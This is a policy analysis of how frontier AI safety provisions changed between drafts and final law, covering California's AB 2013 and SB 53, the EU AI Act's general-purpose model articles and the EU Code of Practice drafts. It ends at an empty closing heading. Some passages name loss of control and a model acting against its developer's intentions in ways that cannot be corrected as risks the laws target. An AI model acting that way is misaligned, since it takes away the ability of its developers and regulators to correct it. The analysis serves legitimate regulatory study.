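# How frontier AI safety provisions changed between draft and final legislative text

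## How safety obligations are written and how amendments change them

Frontier AI safety law is the body of statutes and official codes that places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, several US states and the US Congress have worked on such texts since 2021, and the wording usually changed a great deal between drafts. Legislators narrowed the range of companies covered, turned prohibitions into reporting rules, cut fines, and sometimes added new duties. It is often hard to tell from the wording alone whether a change reduced safety, because a statute's clauses work together and a few words in one can leave the rest without effect.

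### Frontier models and the risks behind the bills

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that "frontier model" has no single agreed definition. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit defined it relatively, as a highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. That definition suits a voluntary pledge, but companies subject to a statute need a clearer threshold, so legislators have mostly used computing power. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and go into many products, and adds duties for those that carry "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

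A model might cause severe harm by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, assisting a major cyberattack, or acting against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot correct. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a law firm's briefing, notes that developers themselves now acknowledge higher risk levels in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomy in their internal model reports. Ordinary liability law mostly applies after someone has been injured, which is too late if the injury is a catastrophe. The developer is also often the only party that holds the test results. The bills were attempts to act before harm occurs and to let someone other than the developer see those results.

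### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Compute thresholds are based on scaling laws, which hold that a model's performance rises predictably with its training computation, data and parameters, as Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Training compute is therefore a rough proxy for a model's capability, which is in turn a rough proxy for its power to do harm. Compute thresholds also limit the regulatory burden, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

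Changing one digit in the exponent of a compute threshold can determine whether a rule covers any existing model. The AI Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that, at the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to have crossed the lower threshold and no known model had crossed the higher one.

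Compute is also an imperfect proxy because a developer can shift spending from training to inference, the stage at which the finished model answers questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for pre-screening but insufficient as a regime. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, adds in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that fixed numbers are especially likely to go out of date. So a clause that lets an agency revise the number, as the AI Act lets the European Commission do,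 is part of the rule's substance. Deleting it would change nothing on the day of adoption but would weaken the rule over time.

### The five parts of a safety provision

*Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds legal rules in EU texts. The software is based on a grammar, developed by scholars of institutions, that splits a rule into an actor, a word of obligation, an action, a condition and an "or else". The paper's example is a town rule that citizens must separate their recyclables before putting out the trash, or else pay a fine. The paper also notes that EU laws often spread these parts over several sentences. An amendment to a penalty article can therefore change a safety duty even if the sentence stating the duty stays the same.

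For AI safety provisions, a slightly different split is more useful because so much of the argument has been about inspection and publicity. The five parts are whom the rule covers, what they must do, who checks, what outsiders see, and what follows a breach. The table starts from an invented provision that bars the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP from releasing it while it poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. An outside auditor checks every year, the developer publishes the auditor's report, and a breach costs up to $10 million. Each row changes only one of the five parts.

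| Part | Small edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Add "and has more than 500 employees" | A 40-person company with an equally dangerous model drops out |
| What they must do | "Must not release" becomes "must describe how it decides whether to release" | The developer may release the model, provided it has published its reasoning |
| Who checks | "An outside auditor" becomes "the developer" | The party in breach is the only one placed to notice |
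| What outsiders see | "Publishes the report" becomes "supplies the report on request" | An authority has to suspect something before it asks |
| What follows a breach | Add "if the breach causes death or serious injury" | No fine is possible until the harm has happened |

California's governor convened an expert working group on frontier models in 2024. In its final report, the group advised against thresholds based on a developer's own properties, such as the employee count in the table, because they may miss key players. Training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

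None of the five parts achieves much alone, and checking is probably the easiest to underrate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US food labels. In federal random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The duty to label accurately remained in force, but the responsible agencies then gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won just two court injunctions over misleading labels.

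AI laws can assign compliance checks to a public agency or to a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines whether a developer does what the law or its own policy requires. Checks can also start with a whistleblower or with an incident report, which notifies an authority that a specified kind of safety failure has occurred. These routes depend on the law's other provisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's own document, notes that many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, and that releasing a model in defiance of the company's safety policy may not be illegal. Whether an employee is protected can therefore depend on whether another clause made the policy binding.

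### Conduct duties and disclosure duties

A conduct duty requires a developer to take or avoid some action because of a risk, such as mitigating it or withholding a dangerous model. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report something, but does not set how safe the model must be. Much of the drafting history of frontier AI law is a shift from conduct duties to disclosure duties.

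Legislatures have good reason to require disclosure instead of writing detailed conduct rules, because nobody has settled standards for what a safe frontier model is and the rules could be wrong. Publication also puts pressure on developers, since rivals, journalists and investors can see who neglects safety. The California report says this could lead to a "race to the top" where outsiders verify what companies publish. But a developer can comply fully with a disclosure duty by accurately describing inadequate precautions. The same report calls transparency an instrumental goal that is often insufficient without verification, and it discusses the critics' charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

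Some provisions combine disclosure with rules of conduct. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. It also allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks, so each developer in effect writes its own conduct rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, which gives developers a reason to keep theirs vague.

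### How texts move

In a US state, committees in one chamber amend a bill before the floor vote, and the other chamber then repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and a veto can shape later law. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and set up the working group. SB 53, which he signed a year later, put the group's recommendations into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. New York adds a stage called the chapter amendment, in which a follow-up law changes a newly signed act on terms agreed with the governor.

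In the EU, the Commission proposes a law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each draft amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle a common text in meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, this process ran from April 2021 to the fifth and final trilogue in December 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

### One edit in full: California's training-data law

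AB 2013, California's law on training-data transparency, is a consumer measure that covers generative AI of any size. It is still a good example of how amendments change obligations, because the text is short, every version is public, and the most important edit is a few words long.

The bill that Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced on January 31, 2024, required developers to post "a description of each dataset" behind their AI systems (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024). It listed five items for the description, including the dataset's source or owner and the dates of collection, and separately required a disclosure about synthetic data. By April 22, the list also included the number of data points, sample values, and whether the data contained copyrighted material or personal information.

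Eight days later the privacy committee proposed replacing the opening words with "a high-level summary of the datasets". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) explains that the items on the list might not be trade secrets individually, but together they could let competitors work out precisely what data had gone into a model. In a case study of the bill, Shen and colleagues connect the edit to early objections about feasibility, vague terms and trade secrets. The committee saw no good case for two of the industry coalition's requests, a broad exemption for products already on sale and an express ban on private lawsuits.

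The removal of "each" may matter as much as the more noticeable addition of "high-level". Under the old wording, a developer with a thousand datasets had to describe every one, whereas the new wording lets it describe them together.

Later amendments weakened the bill further. The June version, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), let developers give data-point counts "in general ranges" and exempted aircraft systems and certain national security systems. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) shows that the Senate then dropped sample values and limited the bill to generative AI. Developers no longer had to give "a description of" any cleaning of the data, only to state "whether there was any". Other Senate edits strengthened the bill by extending the duty to substantial modifications of existing systems and removing a clause that would have let developers of older systems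 report only what was "reasonably available". The final text, however, covers only systems released since the start of 2022.

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) on September 28, 2024. Like the January draft, the enacted text names no enforcing agency and sets no penalty. That leaves the state's general unfair competition law, under which, Shen and colleagues note, civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. They add that a frank disclosure can lead to a copyright or privacy suit, so a developer may rationally prefer to risk the penalty.

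OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documents. OpenAI's is short and general. Google covers products from Search to YouTube in one brief statement, acknowledging that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic's document is the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to surrender trade secrets. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The dispute has since reached the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief arguing for greater transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

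### The baseline problem and the test of substance

Whether the legislature weakened AB 2013 depends on the baseline text, which is the earlier version chosen for comparison. The final text has a much longer list than the January draft, with twelve items that include copyright and personal information, but it is plainly thinner than the April 22 draft. An advocate can accurately cite either comparison, so a claim that a law was "watered down" means little until its author names the baseline.

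The choice of baseline also matters for SB 53. In its *SB 53* analysis of July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "narrower than its predecessor"; by September it called the bill "much narrower". Both comparisons were with SB 1047, which never became law. Compared with what California law required of frontier developers before 2025, SB 53 consists mostly of additions. The EU has even more possible baselines, since the Commission, the Parliament and the Council each had its own text.

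To judge whether an amendment weakened safety obligations, it is more useful to compare how the draft and final texts would treat a developer that has found its own model to be dangerous than to count words or clauses. If the draft would have stopped, detected or penalised that developer and the final text would not, the amendment removed safety content, however technical it looked. If both texts would treat the developer the same way, the change was probably one of drafting or cost, however fiercely people fought over it. The same comparison can identify amendments that strengthen a text. It does not cover developers that never check whether their models are dangerous. Deleting a duty to test for dangerous capabilities leaves fewer developers with a finding to act on, so it must also count as a loss of detection.

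AB 2013 can be used to test how amendments change a safety obligation, with unlawfully obtained data standing in for a dangerous model. Neither the April draft nor the final law would have stopped a developer from using the data, and the penalty was the same in both. The draft would have made the data easier to detect, because it required developers to disclose the source of each dataset and sample values, while under the final law a general statement about the whole collection may be enough. No version of the bill, however, offered a way to query the training data directly, which Shen and colleagues argue is the minimum for someone who wants to know whether their own data went into a model.

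## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The version that became law in June 2024 has six articles on them. In between, the Council, the Parliament and a group of three national governments each favoured a different design. The final text covers fewer models than the Parliament's version and sets fewer requirements for them, but it has better enforcement.

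### The 2021 proposal: rules for uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted AI by use into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Most duties fell on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. (Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.) These providers had to manage risks, keep documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which for many uses meant certifying it themselves. Most breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

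A general-purpose model has no specific use, so it fitted none of these levels. The initial draft did not include such models, as the scholarly note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* points out, and they were added because of the spread of generative AI. The 2021 text came closest to covering them in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. It listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies building on their work. Under that draft, a developer that discovered its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen would have had no duty to act on the finding unless it was selling the chatbot for one of the listed uses.

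### The Council's 2022 position: rules to be written later

The member states agreed their position on December 6, 2022, the date of the press release in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the public debate that followed had little influence on the Council's text.

The Council added a new title on "general purpose AI systems", a category broad enough to include speech-recognition software. If such a system could be used in a high-risk way, its provider would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. The Council left the Commission to define these adapted requirements in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, after a detailed impact assessment, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). Providers would be exempt if, in good faith, they ruled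 out all high-risk uses in their instructions. National authorities would check compliance, and the fines were the same as for high-risk systems.

Some of the sharpest criticism of this delegation came from industry. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, argued that the requirements for general-purpose providers were the central question and that legislators should not leave them to the EU's administration. Companies could not know what the rules would require of them, though the Commission could equally have written very light requirements.

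For frontier risks, the bigger weakness of the Council's approach was that it tied the rules to high-risk uses. The Act's list of those uses doesn't include designing nerve agents, and nobody markets a model for that purpose. The approach might have made a recruitment tool built on a language model safer, but it would have done little to limit what a malicious user could get directly from the model.

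### Parliament's Article 28b: duties on the model itself

The European Parliament voted in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's public release. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The Parliament's text added Article 28b, which applied to foundation models even before anyone had built a product on them.

The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a parliamentary working draft from April, had defined a "foundational model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. It also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", without giving a number. Article 28b instead covered every foundation model, whatever its size, and expressly included models under open-source licences.

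The text the European Parliament adopted required providers to meet a set of duties before releasing a model. They had to demonstrate that they had identified, reduced and mitigated "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to design the model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research for a system's openness to correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it. Other duties covered the suitability of training data, energy use, documentation for downstream companies, a quality management system and registration in an EU database. Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their copyrighted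 training data.

No other version of the Act had a conduct duty this broad, but it was less strict than its wording suggests. The word "appropriate" left the standard to later guidance and the courts. Outside checking was optional, because the article mentioned involving independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. Providers also had to document any risks they could not mitigate, which implies that they could release a model with some of those risks remaining, and the article set no limit on how high the remaining risk could be.

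Foundation model providers were the first to assess their own compliance, and they had to keep their technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Their maximum fine for most breaches was €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, half the Council's figure.

### The three-country paper and the argument about applications

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated on the member states' behalf. In October it suggested a tiered plan, with transparency rules for all foundation models and extra duties for "very capable" ones. Like the Parliament's position, the plan would regulate models directly, but it would spare smaller developers most of the obligations.

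In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed it. Their joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters put it in a report carried by the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The code would follow principles that the G7 countries had already agreed. Developers of foundation models would publish technical data sheets describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There would be no sanctions at first (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023)). The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is unclear, but it seems to have meant that every developer would need to follow a code, although the Act would not set the code's content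 or, initially, punish anyone for breaking it.

According to TechInformed, the paper stated that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI systems. This argument has considerable merit. The same model can draft a marketing email or rank job applicants, and only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. Lawmakers can set standards for hiring that a labour regulator can check, but a rule about the model has to anticipate every use. The three governments also opposed "un-tested norms", which was a fair objection in 2023, when nobody could have said what an auditor should measure to establish that a model was appropriately corrigible.

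Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies training their own foundation models, and critics at the time attributed the paper to pressure from them. The lobbying does not show that the argument was wrong, and governments that wanted a European rival to OpenAI had their own reasons to make it. But the position did suit model developers, because the rules the three governments were content to keep were those on applications, which fall largely on the companies that build products from models.

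That is also the basis of one reply to the paper. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates the companies along the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and asks how the law should divide duties between them. A small software company that rents access to a model cannot retrain it and knows little about how the developer tested it. If the law binds only that company, it is responsible for flaws it cannot fix. A rule that covers only applications can therefore be harder on small European businesses than a rule for developers, even though its supporters defended it as the innovation-friendly option.

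Other critics objected to the self-regulation, arguing that a code with no outside check and no penalty would amount to a statement of ethical principles. On November 28, a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern.

The hardest problem for the three governments, at least for frontier models, is that some of the worst harms involve no regulated application. Someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a toxin is not deploying a recruitment tool or a medical device, and will not follow the Act's rules for deployers, so the law can usefully bind only the developer. A data sheet listing the model's intended uses would not hinder such a user.

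### The compromise of November 2023

The Commission and the Spanish presidency looked for a text that kept binding duties but moved most of the detail into codes. On November 28, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full draft in a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency wrote that the Council's and the Parliament's approaches targeted different parts of the AI value chain but seemed to be driven by the same concerns.

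The draft replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and created a higher category for models "with systemic risk". A model would enter that category through its capabilities or its reach. The draft presumed the necessary capabilities if training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the necessary reach once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A new AI Office could designate further models. By Pistillo and Villalobos's count, no known model had crossed the compute threshold even a year later, so at first most models in the category would have qualified through their reach.

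All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate their models with standardised protocols, document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright, publish a summary of their training content and mark synthetic output so that software could detect it. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and help the Commission organise the drafting of codes of practice.

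The Act gave a role to the codes that the three governments had wanted. A provider could show compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved, which gave it "a presumption of conformity". A provider that did not follow the code had to show the Commission an adequate alternative way to comply. Unlike the three-country paper, the Act imposed a legal duty that applied even to a company that ignored the code. Supervision moved from national authorities to the AI Office within the Commission. The Council of the EU note called the Office the first body worldwide with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

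This draft also kept the Council's 2022 idea. A provider whose general-purpose system could serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet adapted high-risk requirements, which the Commission would specify within 18 months. Under a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses would need technical means to prevent them, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. The final Act has no such duty, so the Council gave up its original design on this point.

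### The final text: two tiers

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and Articles 51 to 56 keep the two-tier structure. These articles apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The lower tier consists mostly of disclosure duties. *Article 53* requires providers to document their model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers must also give downstream companies the information those companies need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations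 on GPAI providers*). Open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform downstream companies, unless they carry systemic risk.

A model enters the upper tier when it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the figure in the November draft and low enough to cover existing models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it must show why. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the criteria for doing so now include the number of business users.

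Article 55 gives providers in the upper tier four more duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from the model's development. The November draft had mentioned only placing the model on the market, putting it into service and use. The added word matters for a model that a company runs internally for months before release.
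- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, which in practice largely means preventing theft of the trained model.

The first code of practice under Article 56, finished in July 2025, contains most of the practical detail on how to meet these duties. The Commission alone supervises model providers. It can demand documents, evaluate models and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later.

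*Taxonomy to Regulation* criticises both the open-source exceptions and the upper tier's entry criteria, which it calls "excessively high". The criticism of the threshold is strongest for models just below it. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

### Measured against the Parliament's version

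| | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency draft, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models whose risks the provider must mitigate | All foundation models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with 10,000 business users, or designated | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated |
| Risks in question | Foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, environment, democracy and rule of law | Systemic risks at EU level | Systemic risks at EU level, including from development |
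| Qualities the model must have | "Appropriate" predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Adequate cybersecurity, upper tier only | Adequate cybersecurity, upper tier only |
| Duty to evaluate | All models | All models | Upper tier only, with adversarial testing |
| Incident reports | None in Article 28b | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Open-source models | Fully covered | Exemption under discussion | Partly exempt, unless in the upper tier |

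The most consequential loss is at the lower tier. If a developer found that its mid-sized model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, Article 28b would have required it to reduce that risk before release. Under the final Act, if the model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, the developer only has to record its evaluation results in a file that an authority sees only on request. The final text also has no counterpart to the rule that every provider must comply before release, although a recital says that upper-tier models should be evaluated before they first reach the market.

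The removal of the terms "predictability", "interpretability" and "corrigibility" is harder to assess. They were the only words in any version that described what a safe model should be like, but they were vague enough that a provider could have argued for years over what level was appropriate. A recital in the final Act partly makes up for their removal by listing loss of human control among the possible systemic risks, so a provider in the upper tier can't simply leave that risk out of its assessment.

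The final text is stronger on enforcement. The Parliament's Article 28b did not require incident reports, relied on national authorities and carried a lower maximum fine. Someone worried mainly about the few companies at the frontier could reasonably prefer the final text, though the Parliament's version would better suit someone worried about the next fifty developers.

It is uncertain how much of the narrowing was due to France, Germany and Italy. The Spanish presidency had proposed tiers before the three countries published their paper, so the paper cannot explain the tiers. Its most likely effect is the Act's emphasis on codes of practice.

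### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). The Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on July 27. Its main change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that providers need were late. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

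The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6). The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Instead, it assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. According to the recitals, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The amendment makes codes slightly less official but does not change the requirements in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers over model providers, or the fines in Article 101.

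Compared with the November 2023 draft, the final Act relieved model providers of one duty, the duty to mark synthetic output. It moved that duty to the providers of AI systems, and the Omnibus gave those with systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, another four months to comply.

A change elsewhere in the Act gives the AI Office more power over frontier developers. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. That would normally include a developer's own chatbot. Exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.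 Under the Act's chapter on models, it can access documents and the models themselves but has no right to enter premises. The new provisions let the Office use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so it could probably use evidence from inspecting a chatbot to check whether the developer has met its Article 55 duties on the model.

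## The EU Code of Practice, from first draft to final version

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives model providers a voluntary way to show the AI Office that they meet their binding duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warned that companies that did not sign the Code might face closer scrutiny. All four versions of the Code state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

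The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, the main subject here, is the only one limited to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to November 14, 2024, and the second to December 19. A third followed on March 11, 2025. The Act called for a finished Code by May 2, but the final version was published on July 10, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

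Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. Nine of them handled the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). From the second draft on, the drafters added boxes explaining what they had changed and whose objections they were answering, so the Code's edits are better documented than those of most other texts covered here.

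The choice of baseline text matters a lot for the Code, because several provisions weakened in one draft and recovered in a later one.

### Outside evaluation before release

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the AI Office or an outside evaluator could do. The drafters had not settled what would count as sufficient or who would qualify, and they listed the second point as an open question.

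Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed the duty. A company now needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. Providers had argued that the evaluation industry was too young and that the measure could become a de facto pre-approval regime, while other participants wanted mandatory testing. The draft addressed the concern about pre-approval by making the assessors' findings advisory. A company could release its model against an assessor's recommendation if it recorded the disagreement.

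The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2025) widened the duty again by making outside assessment the default for every systemic risk the company had identified. This default did not apply to a model that was derived from, or at least as safe as, one that had already met the standard. Companies got a grace period until November 2025. They could also reject an evaluator who would not protect their trade secrets, even if that left them with no evaluator.

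The final text keeps the default. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for the first:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
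- The new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- Nothing else known about the new model suggests a material increase in risk.

A developer releasing its most capable model yet should find those conditions hard to meet, so the duty applies where it is most needed. The weakness is in the requirements for the older model used for comparison. That model qualifies if it went through the Code's full risk assessment, but also if it was on the market before July 10, 2025, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model from early 2025 can therefore serve as the safe reference even if no outsider tested it.

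The evaluators' role also narrowed. The first draft suggested that independent experts might review a company's evidence, mitigations and safety framework, whereas the final duty covers only tests of the model. No version required a third-party audit of whether the company follows its own framework. The closest provision was an optional indicator in the December draft, which mentioned a positive assessment by an external auditor.

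### The list of systemic risks

The Code requires signatories to assess certain risks regardless of their own views of them. The November draft listed six: cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The December draft merged automated AI research into loss of control, leaving five.

In March, the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also included privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. The drafters wrote that they still considered such risks serious, but that other laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and the Act's own rules on AI systems, dealt with them better.

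Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that month, objecting that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. This was a slight overstatement, because a signatory still had to assess any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. But the company itself judged which risks met those conditions, and the draft gave it little reason to look for them.

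Both sides of the dispute over whether discrimination is a systemic risk could cite the Act's one-sentence definition of the term. The definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can be read to exclude discrimination because quite small models can discriminate too. But it also lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, which would be odd if risks to those rights never counted.

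The final version is a compromise in which Samwald and colleagues kept the compulsory list at four risks but added a process that every signatory must also follow. The process starts from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The company lists candidate risks, analyses them and decides which are systemic. It must draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material.

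Suppose a company learns that its model, used in thousands of products, treats job applicants of one ethnicity worse. The November and December drafts would have required the company to assess and mitigate large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text restored a duty to consider the problem, which was missing in March, but it does not automatically classify the problem as a systemic risk. The company may conclude that the problem is not specific to frontier capabilities, in which case the safety chapter requires nothing further.

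Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the risks that most concern people worried about catastrophe, stayed on the list throughout. The final text describes all three more fully than the first draft did.

### Performance indicators

The drafters originally planned three layers: general commitments, more specific measures, and key performance indicators to show whether a company had carried the measures out. The first draft left the indicators mostly blank. The second draft had dozens, and the third removed them all.

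Many of the dropped targets were no great loss. One was that the company's framework describe a procedure for 100% of its commitments, which a company could meet by writing a long enough document. Others had more substance. Companies were to give outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and to publish their safety reports within five days of release. A regulator can check whether a company met those deadlines without having to argue about what is "appropriate".

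The drafters said that some stakeholders had read the indicators as compulsory, which they had never intended, and that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. At least one indicator returned as an ordinary rule in a stronger form. The December draft suggested letting researchers publish findings after a 60-day notice period, and the March draft set a limit of 30 days, except where disclosure would significantly increase systemic risk.

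### Incidents and other deadlines

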